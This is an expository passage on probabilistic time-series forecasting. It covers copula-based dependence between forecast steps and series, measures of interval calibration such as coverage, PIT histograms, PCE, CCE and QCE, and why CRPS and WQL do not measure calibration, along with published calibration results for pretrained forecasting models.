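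A Gaussian copula is also limited in how it links extreme events. If the correlation is below 1, the chance that one step is extreme given that its neighbour is extreme falls towards zero as the threshold rises. Perez-Diaz and colleagues therefore suggest a Student-t copula where joint extremes matter. With a correlation of 0.5 and 3 degrees of freedom, that chance levels off at 31%. The difference matters for flood planning, but few historical records contain enough floods to estimate it.

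Baron and colleagues also trained small networks to predict the parameter ρ from recent values, minimising the variogram score. The best network improved on the simple estimate in three of four test datasets. Although they trained it on Chronos-Bolt's quantiles, it often helped the other models too. Adding a second parameter did not improve the results further.

### Several series at once

A supermarket chain that forecasts bread and butter together also needs to model how their sales depend on each other. Choi and colleagues extend the copula to this case without training. They estimate one correlation for every pair of series from values observed at the same time, and one ρ for all series. The correlation between bread on day i and butter on day j is the bread–butter correlation times ρ^|i−j|. They compare this with the Schaake shuffle, a method from weather forecasting that arranges the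 sampled values in the same rank order as values in past stretches of data.

Their test covers 14 tasks with 3 to 28 series each and three models, Chronos-2, TimesFM-3 and TiRex-2. As in the PathFM experiment, all methods receive exactly the same values for each series and step and differ only in how they combine them. With 100 paths, the variogram score improved over independent draws as follows:

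| Dependence included | Score across time | Score across series |
|---|---|---|
| Time only | 21.6% | 0.0% |
| Series only | 0.0% | 4.7% |
| Both | 21.6% | 4.7% |
| Schaake shuffle | 20.1% | 3.9% |

Including dependence over time improved the score on all 14 tasks. Including dependence between series helped on 11 and hurt on three, most of all on weekly new COVID cases in the UK, where the score across series got 9% worse. Including both kinds improved the CRPS of the highest value across all series and steps by 26%, and time dependence alone accounted for nearly all of that gain.

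Choi and colleagues found that setting ρ to 0.9 for every series worked about as well as estimating it. The improvement across time was 20.3% with the fixed value and 21.5% with the estimate on the same data, a difference within the margin of error. The improvement fell to 7% with ρ set to 0.5 and to 15% with 0.99. A forecaster with too little history to estimate ρ could therefore start from 0.9, at least for data as persistent as these.

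The correlations between series need more care, because the scores across series got worse when the team randomly assigned them to the wrong pairs. Their formula also treats time symmetrically, so it cannot represent one series leading another. If wholesale flour prices rise two weeks before bread prices, the copula can link the two prices on the same day but cannot represent bread prices lagging behind flour prices.

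## Measuring whether prediction intervals are calibrated

A 90% interval for one day either contains the outcome or misses it, and neither result shows whether 90% was the right probability. A calibration test therefore needs many forecasts with known outcomes.

### Replaying the past

To test the bakery's model on two years of past sales, we can proceed as follows:

1. Choose cut-off dates in the past, for example every Sunday.
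2. At each cut-off, give the model only what the baker knew by then, and forecast the whole horizon.
3. Save the predicted quantiles for every step at several levels, such as 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9 and 0.95.
4. For each step and level, record a 1 if the actual value is at or below the predicted quantile and a 0 if it is above. Leave out missing values.
5. Average the records over all cut-offs.

This produces 104 forecasts and 77 averages, with one average for each combination of seven steps and eleven levels. Intervals for the week's total, or bands for the whole path, need only one record per cut-off.

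Step 2 is easy to break by accident. If the model uses the weather as an input, it must get the weather forecast from that Sunday, not the weather that followed. If the baker tries five models on these weeks and keeps the one with the best coverage, part of that result is luck, so the baker needs to measure that model's coverage on different weeks to get a fair figure.

A pretrained model may also have seen the test weeks during training. In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced the data behind 22 models. Of the 401 datasets they identified, only 6% had never been in any model's pretraining or fine-tuning data. Comparing dataset names is not a reliable way to find overlap. The same electricity records appear as both "Electricity" and "ECL", and two collections use the same name for different datasets, one of Uber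 rides and one of Lyft rides.

The reliable check is to compare the values themselves. *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?* (Yang, Sehgal and Bayati, 2026) compared 300 stretches of daily rainfall with the published training files of Chronos and, after converting the units, found exact matches for 299. This check misses indirect leakage, where the training data include a related series from the same dates. Meyer and colleagues give the example of a model that learns the 2020 crash from the German DAX index and then forecasts the American S&P 500 over the same weeks.

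*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends testing only on data from after the model's training cut-off, which avoids both problems. But recent data may be easier or harder to forecast for other reasons. Yang and colleagues found that rainfall from 2024 onward was easier to predict than rainfall from 2010–2014, and this difference was about twice as large as the difference between gauges inside and outside the training data. A change in coverage on new data is therefore weak evidence that leakage affected the old result.

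The benefit from leakage may be small. After adjusting for difficulty, Yang and colleagues estimated that any advantage on gauges in the training data was less than 5.2% of Chronos's loss. They also planted exact copies in the training data of several models, and most of the models needed 8 to 80 exposures to fit the copies noticeably better. They estimate that Chronos trained on each day of the rainfall records only about once. However, the 5.2% limit covers only one model family and one kind of data, and it applies to loss, not to the coverage of prediction intervals.

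### Coverage and the PIT histogram

For a given step, let yᵢ be the outcome after cut-off i and qᵢ(α) the predicted quantile at level α. With N cut-offs, the coverage of that quantile is

C(α) = (1/N) × Σᵢ 1[yᵢ ≤ qᵢ(α)]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. A calibrated model has C(α) close to α. The coverage of the 80% interval is C(0.9) − C(0.1), apart from outcomes that fall exactly on the lower end.

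An interval can have the right coverage even when its quantiles are wrong, so both are worth checking. If 15% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile and 5% fall above the 0.9 quantile, the interval still covers 80% of outcomes, but both quantiles are too high. A baker who bakes enough bread to meet the 0.9 quantile of demand would run out half as often as planned and throw away more bread. For this reason, *t₀* (2026), the technical report on The Forecasting Company's models, gives coverage for both the quantiles and the interval.

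The probability integral transform (PIT) checks all levels at once. For each forecast with cumulative distribution F, we compute

u = F(y)

which is the predicted probability of a value no higher than the outcome. If the bakery sells 120 loaves and the model gave an 84% probability to 120 or fewer, u is 0.84. When F is the true distribution and has no jumps, u is at or below 0.3 exactly when y is at or below the 0.3 quantile, which happens 30% of the time. The same holds at every level, so the values of u are uniform and their histogram is flat.

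With sample paths, we can instead count how many paths lie below each outcome and plot a histogram of these ranks. The review *Forecasting* (2020) describes this rank histogram as the discrete equivalent. With nine quantiles, the histogram has ten bars, one for each of the eight gaps between quantiles, one below the lowest quantile and one above the highest.

A U-shaped histogram means that too many outcomes fall in the tails of the forecasts, so the intervals are too narrow. A hump in the middle means they are too wide. A histogram that is tall on the left means the outcomes are mostly low relative to the forecasts, so the forecasts are too high, and one that is tall on the right means they are too low. (*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) has these last two the wrong way round.)

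A flat histogram does not prove that the forecasts are good. In *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007) simulated 10,000 outcomes and four forecasters, all with essentially flat histograms. One forecaster gave the true distribution each time, while another always gave the long-run distribution, like the baker who uses the whole year's sales for every day.

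A third, based on an example by the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, assigned each forecast at random to one of three students. One student's forecasts were half a standard deviation too high, another's were half a standard deviation too low, and the last student's had a standard deviation 30% too large. Every forecast was wrong, but the errors offset each other almost perfectly. Gneiting and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the sharpest forecasts among those that are calibrated.

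### Calibration error in one number

Probabilistic calibration error (PCE) averages the gap between coverage and nominal level:

PCE = average over α of |C(α) − α|

Adler and colleagues use the levels 0.1, 0.2, …, 0.9. PCE is 0 for perfect calibration. With these levels its maximum is 0.5, which occurs when all the outcomes are above every quantile or all are below every quantile.

PCE does not show the direction of the error. For this, Adler and colleagues define the centred calibration error (CCE), which compares each central interval's nominal level s with its coverage and keeps the sign:

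CCE = average over s of (s − coverage of the interval at level s)

The CCE is an average over the 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% intervals. A positive CCE means the intervals contain fewer outcomes than they should, which usually indicates overconfidence. A negative CCE indicates underconfidence.

Scaled interval width (SIW) measures sharpness:

SIW = average over forecasts of (q(high) − q(low)) / (y(high) − y(low))

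The denominator is the distance between the same two quantiles of the observed values, so a baker who forecasts the whole test period's distribution every day has an SIW of 1. Lower values mean narrower intervals.

The table below shows how simple errors affect these measures. True sales and the forecasts are both normally distributed, and true sales have a standard deviation of 20 loaves. The two wrong widths are 3/4 and 5/4 of the true one, values that *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) uses to illustrate the histogram shapes. Columns two to four show the share of PIT values in the lowest tenth, the middle two tenths combined and the highest tenth.

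| Forecast | Lowest | Middle two | Highest | Coverage of 80% interval | PCE | CCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 10% | 20% | 10% | 80% | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation 15 | 17% | 15% | 17% | 66% | 0.045 | +0.10 |
| Standard deviation 25 | 5% | 25% | 5% | 89% | 0.037 | −0.08 |
| Mean 10 loaves too high | 22% | 18% | 4% | 75% | 0.151 | +0.04 |

Adler and colleagues loosely treat a PCE below 0.05 as good calibration. The second forecast meets this threshold, although its 80% interval misses a third of the outcomes, because a wrong width hardly changes coverage at levels near the median, and PCE averages those levels with the outer ones. A biased mean shifts coverage in the same direction at every level. PCE is therefore over three times as high in the last row, even though the 80% interval's coverage there is closer to 80%.

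The last row also shows that a positive CCE can come from bias instead of narrow intervals. Adler and colleagues therefore read CCE together with SIW and diagnose overconfidence when CCE is positive and the intervals are narrow. CCE can also be close to zero when the wide intervals cover too little and the narrow ones too much. If someone uses one particular interval, its coverage is more informative than any of these averages.

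### Why CRPS and weighted quantile loss are not calibration measures

Forecasting leaderboards usually rank models by CRPS or its approximation from a few quantile levels. Divided by the total size of the outcomes, this approximation is called the weighted quantile loss (WQL). For one forecast F and outcome y, CRPS can also be written as

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz

On average, no forecast can beat the true distribution on this score. But a model can lose points either because its probabilities are wrong or because it knows little about the coming day, and the score does not separate the two. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, split it into three parts:

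mean CRPS = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty is the score from always forecasting the overall distribution of outcomes. Discrimination is how much the forecasts would improve on that score after recalibration, and miscalibration is how much recalibration would improve the forecasts' own score.

For example, suppose the bakery's expected sales vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 20 loaves, and actual sales vary around each day's expected sales with a standard deviation of 20 too. Three bakers forecast these sales. The first gives the true distribution for each day. The second gives the right expected sales for each day but halves the standard deviation to 10. The third gives the distribution of sales across all days, which has a standard deviation of 28, as the forecast for every day.

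| Baker | Coverage of 80% interval | CRPS (loaves) | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 80% | 11.3 | 0 | 4.7 | 16.0 |
| Half the standard deviation | 48% | 12.2 | 0.9 | 4.7 | 16.0 |
| Same forecast every day | 80% | 16.0 | 0 | 0 | 16.0 |

The second baker's 80% interval misses more than half of the outcomes, but this baker still scores much better than the third, who is perfectly calibrated. Halving the standard deviation makes the score only 8% worse than the best possible score, and a slightly better estimate of each day's mean could make up for that. An overconfident model can therefore rank above a calibrated one on a leaderboard.

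In their glucose test, Adler and colleagues forecast 64 readings ahead, at five-minute intervals, for 16 people who wore glucose monitors. They compared five foundation models with ARIMA and N-BEATS, a neural network that they trained on the glucose data. The table also gives the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) of the median forecast, which measures only point accuracy. Lower is better in every column.

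| Model | WQL | MASE | PCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 56.3 | 5.96 | 0.141 |
| TiRex | 56.6 | 5.84 | 0.031 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 57.9 | 5.99 | 0.033 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 58.2 | 6.05 | 0.050 |
| YingLong | 58.4 | 6.04 | 0.042 |
| Chronos-Bolt | 61.2 | 6.36 | 0.036 |
| N-BEATS | 64.9 | 7.33 | 0.092 |

A good WQL does not imply good calibration. ARIMA has the best WQL of the seven models but is the worst calibrated. Its CCE of −0.28 means that its intervals contain, on average, 28 percentage points more of the outcomes than they should. They are also about twice as wide as the spread of the readings. The rankings by WQL and MASE differ only in two swapped pairs of neighbours. ARIMA's WQL is only 0.5% better than TiRex's, but their PCEs differ by a factor of more than four.

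Adler and colleagues base their criticism on *Beyond Pinball Loss* (2020), which argues that the pinball loss can be inadequate for both evaluating and training quantile models. The same objection applies to the mean scaled interval score, which adds a penalty for outcomes outside the interval to the interval's width.

On some data, WQL barely depends on the model. In the rainfall records that Yang and colleagues used, about 73% of days were dry. The median WQL of Chronos's forecasts was 1.0000, the same as the score for predicting zero rainfall every day. The score changed only in the third decimal place between models with 20 million and 709 million parameters.

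### Errors that cancel in an average

Suppose an 80% interval covers 95% of outcomes at step 1 and 65% at step 2. Pooled over both steps, it covers exactly 80%, so a baker who checked only the pooled figure would not notice that tomorrow's interval is too wide and the next day's is too narrow.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* defines a series of measures that remove such cancellation one stage at a time. Let C_h(α) be the coverage at step h, and H the number of steps. The pooled version of PCE averages coverage over the steps before comparing it with the nominal level:

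PCE_pool = average over α of |(1/H) Σ_h C_h(α) − α|

The horizon-wise version computes the error at each step first:

PCE_avg = average over α and h of |C_h(α) − α|

If the misses in our example are split evenly between the two sides, 2.5% of outcomes fall below the 0.1 quantile at step 1 and 17.5% at step 2. The pooled error at that level is 0, but the horizon-wise error is 7.5 percentage points. Similarly, when Moirai-Small forecasts hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, coverage errors of up to 38 points at different hours cancel out in the pooled measure, so PCE_pool is only 0.008 while PCE_avg is 0.098.

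Errors can also cancel within a step. Suppose sales exceed the 0.9 quantile on 2% of days when the model predicts a busy day and on 18% when it predicts a quiet one. If the two kinds of day are equally common, the average is the correct 10%, but the baker runs out on quiet days nearly twice as often as planned. The quantile-conditioned error (QCE) therefore compares only forecasts with similar predicted values:

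QCE_avg = average over α and h of E|P(Y_h ≤ q_h(α) | q_h(α)) − α|

Here P is the probability that the outcome falls below the quantile, given the quantile's predicted value, and E is the average over those predicted values. QCE_max is the value at the worst step instead of the average over steps.

The measures always have the same order:

PCE_pool ≤ PCE_avg ≤ QCE_avg ≤ QCE_max

The first two inequalities hold because the absolute value of an average is never larger than the average of the absolute values. For example, errors of +15 and −15 points average to 0, but their absolute values average to 15. PCE_pool averages signed errors over steps and then takes the absolute value, while PCE_avg takes the absolute value at each step and then averages. The error at each step is itself an average of signed errors over forecasts with different predicted values, and QCE_avg takes absolute values before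 that averaging too. The last inequality holds because an average cannot exceed the largest value in it.

Estimating QCE is harder than estimating PCE because few forecasts have exactly the same predicted quantile. The calibration study sorts forecasts by predicted value and fits a coverage curve that never falls. This avoids having to choose groups, but it can miss cases where coverage falls as the predicted value rises. The curve also shows some pattern even in pure noise. In tests with fewer than 50 forecast windows, noise accounted for 0.043 of the 0.063 average gap between QCE_avg and PCE_avg.

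Overcoverage and undercoverage can also cancel out over time. An 80% interval that covers 85% of outcomes in calm periods and 65% in volatile ones has an average coverage of 80% if a quarter of the periods are volatile. *Improving Conditional Coverage in Time-Series Foundation Models via Direct Volatility Modeling* reports this pattern for several pretrained models, whose intervals cover too few outcomes in volatile periods even though their average coverage is nearly correct.

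To detect it, *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* (2026) computes coverage over a rolling window of 100 time steps and takes the root mean square of its distance from the nominal level. This measure is never zero in practice, because even with perfect calibration and independent misses, coverage over 100 steps varies by about 4 points around 80%.

Average coverage across datasets depends on how the datasets are weighted. *t₀* compares pooling all forecast steps, which gives the largest datasets the most weight, with weighting each dataset equally. The t0-alpha model's median had exactly 50% coverage when pooled, but with equal weights, coverage was 0.4 to 2.5 percentage points too low at every quantile from 0.2 upward.

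### How precise a coverage figure is

With N independent windows, measured coverage varies around the true coverage c with a standard error of

√(c(1 − c)/N)

For 90% coverage and 500 windows, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/500) = 0.013, or about 1.3 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated 90% interval would therefore cover between about 87% and 93% of outcomes in most tests. With the bakery's 104 Sundays, the standard error is 2.9 points, so coverage of 86% would be weak evidence of overconfidence.

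Because PCE takes absolute values, noise makes it positive even for a perfectly calibrated model. At a single step, such a model has an average PCE of about 0.034 with 100 independent windows and 0.015 with 500. It helps to compare models on the same windows and to compare each result with these values instead of zero.

Overlapping windows make the standard error larger than the formula gives. If the baker makes a seven-day forecast every day instead of every Sunday, there are seven times as many forecasts, but a surprise festival falls into seven of them and probably puts the outcome outside the interval in most. Forecasts for different days are related too, because two seven-day-ahead forecasts made a day apart share six days of unforeseen events.

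We can calculate the effect for a perfect model of the process x_t = 0.9 x_{t−1} + ε_t. If the model makes a new forecast at each of 500 consecutive steps, the standard error of the measured coverage of its 90% intervals is 1.3 percentage points one step ahead, the same as for 500 independent windows, because the one-step errors are independent. Ten steps ahead, the standard error is about 2.8 points, the same as for about 115 independent windows.

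Published forecast counts can be misleading when forecast windows overlap. Adler and colleagues forecast 64 steps from each cut-off and moved the cut-off by only 1, 4 or 8 steps at a time. Their glucose test has 13,840 forecasts, but about 1,700 readings from each of 16 people could fill only about 420 non-overlapping windows of 64 steps, even with no readings set aside as context.

Series can also depend on each other. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022) warns that errors in forecasts made on the same date may be correlated, which can invalidate standard tests of whether PIT values are uniform. A common remedy is to estimate the standard error by resampling whole groups of related forecasts, such as all forecasts for one shop. A group may need to include more than one series. Yang and colleagues first resampled individual rain gauges, then two-degree map squares, because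 nearby gauges record the same storms. Switching to squares raised their upper limit on the effect of leakage from 5.2% to 5.7%.

### Zeros, counts and tails

Coverage is also misleading when one exact value is common. If a model predicts the true distribution for the shop that sells a piano on one day in 20, all nine deciles are zero. Sales are at or below zero on 95% of days, so every decile has a coverage of 95%, and PCE is 0.45 even though the forecast is perfect. The same happens with solar power at night, and to a lesser degree with any small counts.

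If the model gives a full distribution, a randomized PIT solves this problem:

u = P(Y < y) + v × P(Y = y)

Here v is a random number between 0 and 1. On a day without a sale, u falls at random between 0 and 0.95, and on a day with a sale it falls above 0.95, so the histogram is flat again. We usually cannot compute P(Y = y) for a model that outputs only quantiles, so it is more practical to report series with many identical values separately. When the calibration study excluded datasets in which more than 5% of the values were identical, its average gap between QCE and PCE fell only from 0.035 to 0.033.

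Most published tests use only the deciles, so they can miss miscalibration in the outer tenths of the distribution. For example, t0-alpha's lowest and highest quantiles are 0.1 and 0.9, and its software returns one of these when a user requests a level outside that range. On GIFT-Eval, 10.9% of outcomes fell below its "1% quantile", although the share of outcomes below each quantile between 0.1 and 0.9 was within 1.4 percentage points of the nominal level.

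Testing the tails takes much more data. With 500 independent windows, we expect only five outcomes below a correct 1% quantile, and the standard error of the observed share is 0.44 percentage points, nearly half of the 1% we want to check. Reducing it to 0.2 points takes about 2,500 independent windows, or 48 years of Sundays at the bakery.

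## How well calibrated current models are

Most published tests of forecasting models report accuracy or CRPS, and few measure calibration directly. Two that do differ much less in their measurements than in their conclusions. Adler and colleagues concluded in 2025 that time series foundation models are generally well calibrated, while *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models*, a November 2026 study of 14 models, describes miscalibration as widespread. Averaged over whole datasets, the better models' quantiles miss their nominal levels by about five percentage points or less. The errors are larger at individual forecast steps, for unusually high or low forecasts, and in volatile periods.

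### Five models on six datasets

Adler and colleagues tested Chronos-Bolt, TimesFM 2.0, Moirai 2.0, TiRex and YingLong, a Transformer with bidirectional attention. Each model forecast 64 steps, which all five can do in a single pass, so none had to take its own forecasts as input. For comparison, they trained N-BEATS on an early part of each dataset and refitted ARIMA before every forecast. The table gives the range of results for the five pretrained models. A positive centred calibration error (CCE) means intervals cover too few outcomes.

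| Dataset | PCE, pretrained models | PCE, N-BEATS | PCE, ARIMA | CCE, pretrained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 0.012–0.015 | 0.061 | 0.176 | −0.024 to +0.007 |
| Shop sales, daily | 0.031–0.052 | 0.108 | 0.131 | −0.026 to +0.051 |
| Glucose, every 5 minutes | 0.031–0.050 | 0.092 | 0.141 | −0.050 to +0.034 |
| Heart rate, every second | 0.048–0.077 | 0.121 | 0.204 | −0.061 to +0.105 |
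| New York crime reports, daily | 0.014–0.035 | 0.103 | 0.168 | −0.041 to +0.015 |
| US patents, monthly | 0.154–0.259 | 0.242 | 0.247 | +0.028 to +0.201 |

Outside the patent data, 20 of the 25 PCE values for pretrained models are at or below 0.05, and the highest is 0.077. The CCE values lie on both sides of zero, so the models as a group are neither overconfident nor underconfident. YingLong comes closest to an exception, with a positive CCE on every dataset except the reviews and the narrowest intervals of the five models on the glucose, heart-rate and crime data.

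The small CCE values make the PCE results more reassuring. In the last section, the forecast whose standard deviation was a quarter too small also had a PCE below 0.05, but its CCE was +0.10. Outside the patent data, only YingLong on heart rates has a CCE that high.

As far as Adler and colleagues know, Moirai 2.0 and YingLong were trained on the shop sales data, and none of the five models was trained on the other datasets. Training on the shop sales did not visibly improve calibration. On that dataset, Moirai 2.0 had the most accurate median forecasts, but it and YingLong had the two highest PCEs of the five models.

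PCE generally rose as forecasts reached further ahead, though it hardly changed on the review data. At step 64, it was still near or below 0.05 on the review, sales and crime data.

### What went wrong on the patent data

All the models did badly on the patent series. Adler and colleagues call them overconfident there because every CCE is positive, but narrow intervals explain only part of the error. Moirai 2.0 had a PCE of 0.154 and a CCE of 0.046, almost the same as the forecast in the last section that had the right width but too high a mean (0.151 and 0.04). Most of the models therefore seem to have misjudged the level or trend of patent filings. YingLong's intervals were also clearly too narrow, with a CCE of 0.201.

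Across datasets, less accurate forecasts were also worse calibrated. The correlation between PCE and the scaled error of the median forecast was 0.90, though much of it must come from the patent data, which had by far the largest values of both. Adler and colleagues found no such link between series within a dataset. The glucose forecasts also had large scaled errors, but their PCE stayed at or below 0.05, so a model can be well calibrated even when its predictions are inaccurate.

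### How far to trust the baselines

Outside the patent data, ARIMA's PCE is two to fifteen times that of the pretrained models, but the test probably computed ARIMA's quantiles incorrectly. Adler and colleagues ran all the methods on pure Gaussian noise, for which ARIMA's assumptions hold exactly. ARIMA had the most accurate point forecasts, but its intervals were 2.03 times as wide as the spread of the data, where the correct ratio is 1.

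An estimation error of this size is hard to explain, because even 64 values are enough to estimate the standard deviation of Gaussian noise with a standard error of about 9%. ARIMA's CCE on the noise was −0.24, close to the −0.25 that would result from doubling the width of a perfect forecast. On the five real datasets other than patents, ARIMA's CCE was between −0.26 and −0.41, so the same doubling could account for most of its apparent underconfidence there.

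N-BEATS is also a fairly weak baseline here. The team chose the network's settings by weighted quantile loss on its training data, a measure that does not reveal overfitting. N-BEATS was underconfident on most of the real datasets but overconfident on the patents data (CCE +0.32) and on both simulated series.

The pretrained models' own PCE values are better evidence than the comparison because they don't depend on these baselines. On the Gaussian noise, which is a useful control, the five models had PCEs between 0.004 and 0.012. This shows that they don't narrow their intervals around patterns that aren't there.

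### Replacing the output head

All five models have quantile heads by default. To find out whether this explains their calibration, Adler and colleagues kept each model's network fixed, stored the representations it produced, and trained new heads on them. They used TSMixup, a large training collection from the Chronos project that is separate from the six test datasets. The heads were:

- a new quantile head, as a control
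- a Gaussian
- a Student-t
- a mixture of a Gaussian, a Student-t, a log-normal and a Laplace distribution, modelled on the head of Moirai 1.x (the Laplace replaced the negative binomial, which had trouble converging)
- mixtures of five Gaussians and of five Student-t distributions

The retrained quantile heads forecast as well as the originals. The quantile, Student-t and mixture heads had very similar calibration errors on all the datasets, while the single Gaussian head had larger errors in most cases. Its CCE was always lower than the other heads', which means its intervals were too wide. The choice of head barely affected the accuracy of the median forecasts.

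Adler and colleagues suggest that the Gaussian is not flexible enough. This fits the earlier example of a Gaussian trained by negative log-likelihood (NLL) on Student-t data, for which we calculate a CCE of −0.13 and a PCE of 0.058. The calibration measures in this experiment only go up to the 80% interval, where that Gaussian is too wide. Its 99% interval is too narrow, so an "underconfident" result does not mean that a Gaussian head is the cautious choice for a team that needs extreme quantiles.

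Adler and colleagues think these models avoid the overconfidence common in image and text models because they train directly on a quantile loss, which rewards calibration. But in the experiment, the Student-t heads, which developers normally train by NLL, were just as well calibrated. NLL also rewards calibration, since the true distribution minimises it. The quantile loss may still have mattered, because all the underlying networks had learned their representations with quantile heads before the swap. A fairer test of NLL would be to train the whole model with it from the start.

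### Fourteen models on GIFT-Eval

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (November 2026) covers more models and far more data. It uses the short-term tasks of 55 GIFT-Eval configurations. A configuration is one dataset at one sampling frequency, so Seattle traffic speeds at five-minute, hourly and daily intervals are three configurations. All the models forecast the same windows. For models that produce samples, the study takes the deciles from 100 paths.

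The table shows average errors for ten of the models. It uses three measures from the last section, which are the pooled error (PCE_pool), the error by step (PCE_avg) and the conditioned error (QCE_avg).

| Model | Output | Pooled error | Error by step | Conditioned error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1 Large | Mixture | 0.048 | 0.078 | 0.123 |
| TiRex | Quantiles | 0.050 | 0.080 | 0.116 |
| Chronos-Bolt Base | Quantiles | 0.051 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
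| Moirai-MoE Base | Mixture | 0.053 | 0.083 | 0.120 |
| Moirai 1.1 Base | Mixture | 0.054 | 0.083 | 0.122 |
| TabPFN-TS | Bins | 0.063 | 0.087 | 0.120 |
| Chronos-2 | Quantiles | 0.064 | 0.092 | 0.123 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Quantiles | 0.074 | 0.101 | 0.125 |
| Chronos-T5 Base | Bins | 0.102 | 0.124 | 0.149 |
| Sundial | Generated paths | 0.147 | 0.168 | 0.196 |

The first five models are too close to rank, because their pooled errors have standard errors of about 0.007. Comparing paired results on the same datasets would be more precise. Size made little difference in Moirai 1.1 and Chronos-T5, whose small versions had pooled errors within 0.005 of the larger ones. Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5 had larger pooled errors than the older TiRex and Chronos-Bolt. In one example, Chronos-2's 90% intervals for daily Seattle traffic covered only 77% of outcomes.

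Part of the increase from left to right in the table is noise, because finer divisions leave fewer forecasts in each group. To measure this noise for the conditioned error, the study randomly swaps the records of hits and misses between series. Swapping them removes any real link between coverage and predicted value, so any increase that remains is due to chance. For the better models, chance accounts for roughly half the increase from the error by step to the conditioned error. TiRex's increase, for example, falls from 0.037 to 0.017. A fairer estimate of the conditioned error for these models is therefore about 0.10 rather than 0.12.

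The remaining differences are real in most cases. In 82% of model and dataset combinations, coverage varied more between steps than chance would explain, and in 65% the same was true across predicted values. If there were no real differences, each figure would be about 5%.

Longer forecasts had larger errors. On the 21 configurations with tasks of several lengths, the pooled error averaged over all the models was 0.056 for short tasks (49 steps on average) and 0.097 for long ones (737 steps on average). The error at the worst step rose from 0.130 to 0.297. These averages include both models that forecast the whole horizon in one pass and models that build on their own forecasts, so they don't show how much of the increase is due to feedback.

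### Chronos-T5 and Sundial

Chronos-T5 and Sundial stand out in this study because their errors are large even in the pooled measure. Sundial's nominal 80% interval covered only 40% of outcomes. If the true distribution were normal and the forecast correctly centred, an interval with that coverage would be about two-fifths as wide as it should be.

A breakdown by quantile level suggests that these two models fail differently from the better ones. The table shows the average error by step at five levels, for the 42 configurations with at least 50 forecast windows:

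| Quantile level | Moirai 1.1 Base | Chronos-2 | Chronos-T5 Small | Sundial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.133 | 0.154 |
| 0.10 | 0.051 | 0.058 | 0.143 | 0.202 |
| 0.50 | 0.087 | 0.102 | 0.110 | 0.118 |
| 0.90 | 0.042 | 0.046 | 0.104 | 0.193 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.066 | 0.128 |

For Moirai and Chronos-2, the error is largest near the median. Making a forecast too wide or too narrow hardly changes coverage there, so the whole forecast must have been too high or too low at many individual steps. Some of this error is noise, which is also greatest at the median, and some may come from unexpected events that affected many series on the same date. For Sundial, the error is much larger at the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles than at the median, which is typical of intervals that are too narrow. Chronos-T5 shows a milder version of this pattern, with most of the extra error at the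 lower quantiles.

About 14% of outcomes fell below Chronos-T5 Small's 1% quantile, and about 16% fell below Sundial's. Someone using these quantiles to plan for a one-in-a-hundred low would see it happen about once in seven forecasts. The better models are much safer but still imprecise, because an average error of 0.010 at the 1% level is as large as the level itself.

Using 500 paths instead of 100 changed the errors very little, so too few samples can't explain the results. For Chronos-T5, the default top-k setting, which limits sampling to the 50 most likely tokens, might explain them. The study reports the number of paths but no change to this setting. If it kept the default, the 0.10 partly reflects the sampler rather than the distribution that Chronos-T5 learned. Rerunning the test with every token allowed would show whether it does.

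### Pollution peaks and traffic jams

Even a model with a small pooled error can be unreliable exactly when its forecast matters most. The study demonstrates this by sorting the forecasts for each step by their predicted quantile and comparing the lowest fifth with the highest. In every cell of this table, the correct value is 10%:

| Model and data | Below the 0.1 quantile, lowest fifth | Below the 0.1 quantile, highest fifth | Above the 0.9 quantile, lowest fifth | Above the 0.9 quantile, highest fifth |
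|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 1.1 Small, hourly air pollution | 2% | 26% | 12% | 9% |
| Chronos-T5 Small, Seattle traffic speed every 5 minutes | 15% | 22% | 29% | 4% |
| Moirai 1.1 Base, daily electricity use | 8% | 17% | 14% | 5% |
| TiRex, weekly electricity use | 6% | 12% | 11% | 4% |

Moirai's pollution forecasts have a pooled error of only 0.015 because two opposite errors largely cancel in the average. When the model predicts a pollution peak, the air turns out cleaner than the predicted 0.1 quantile more than a quarter of the time. When it predicts clean air, only 2% of outcomes fall below that quantile. A city that restricts traffic whenever the 0.1 quantile passes a legal limit would expect one unnecessary restriction in ten and could get more than twice as many.

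The traffic forecasts have a pooled error of 0.031. When Chronos-T5 predicts very low speeds (congestion), 29% of the actual speeds are above its 0.9 quantile. When it predicts fast traffic, only 4% are.

In all four cases, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low. One possible cause is that the models overestimate how long a recent spike or dip will last. Differences between series could also produce this pattern, for instance if all the high forecasts came from one polluted measuring station. The study tested this by rescaling every forecast by the mean and standard deviation of its context, which barely changed the average conditioned error, from 0.112 to 0.110.

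The study picked these cases because their pooled errors are small and their conditional errors are significant, so the percentages are not typical of all forecasts. Its estimation method can miss the opposite error, in which forecasts stay too close to the average, so we can't tell from these results how common that error is.

### Volatile periods

Coverage can also change over the months as a series becomes more or less predictable. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals* tests this with Chronos-Bolt Small, Moirai 2.0 Small and TimesFM 2.5 on four daily series: bike rentals in Washington, electricity demand in New York State, nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena, and the flow of the Colorado River in Utah. Each model forecasts the next 16 days from the past 256, starting from every day in the test period.

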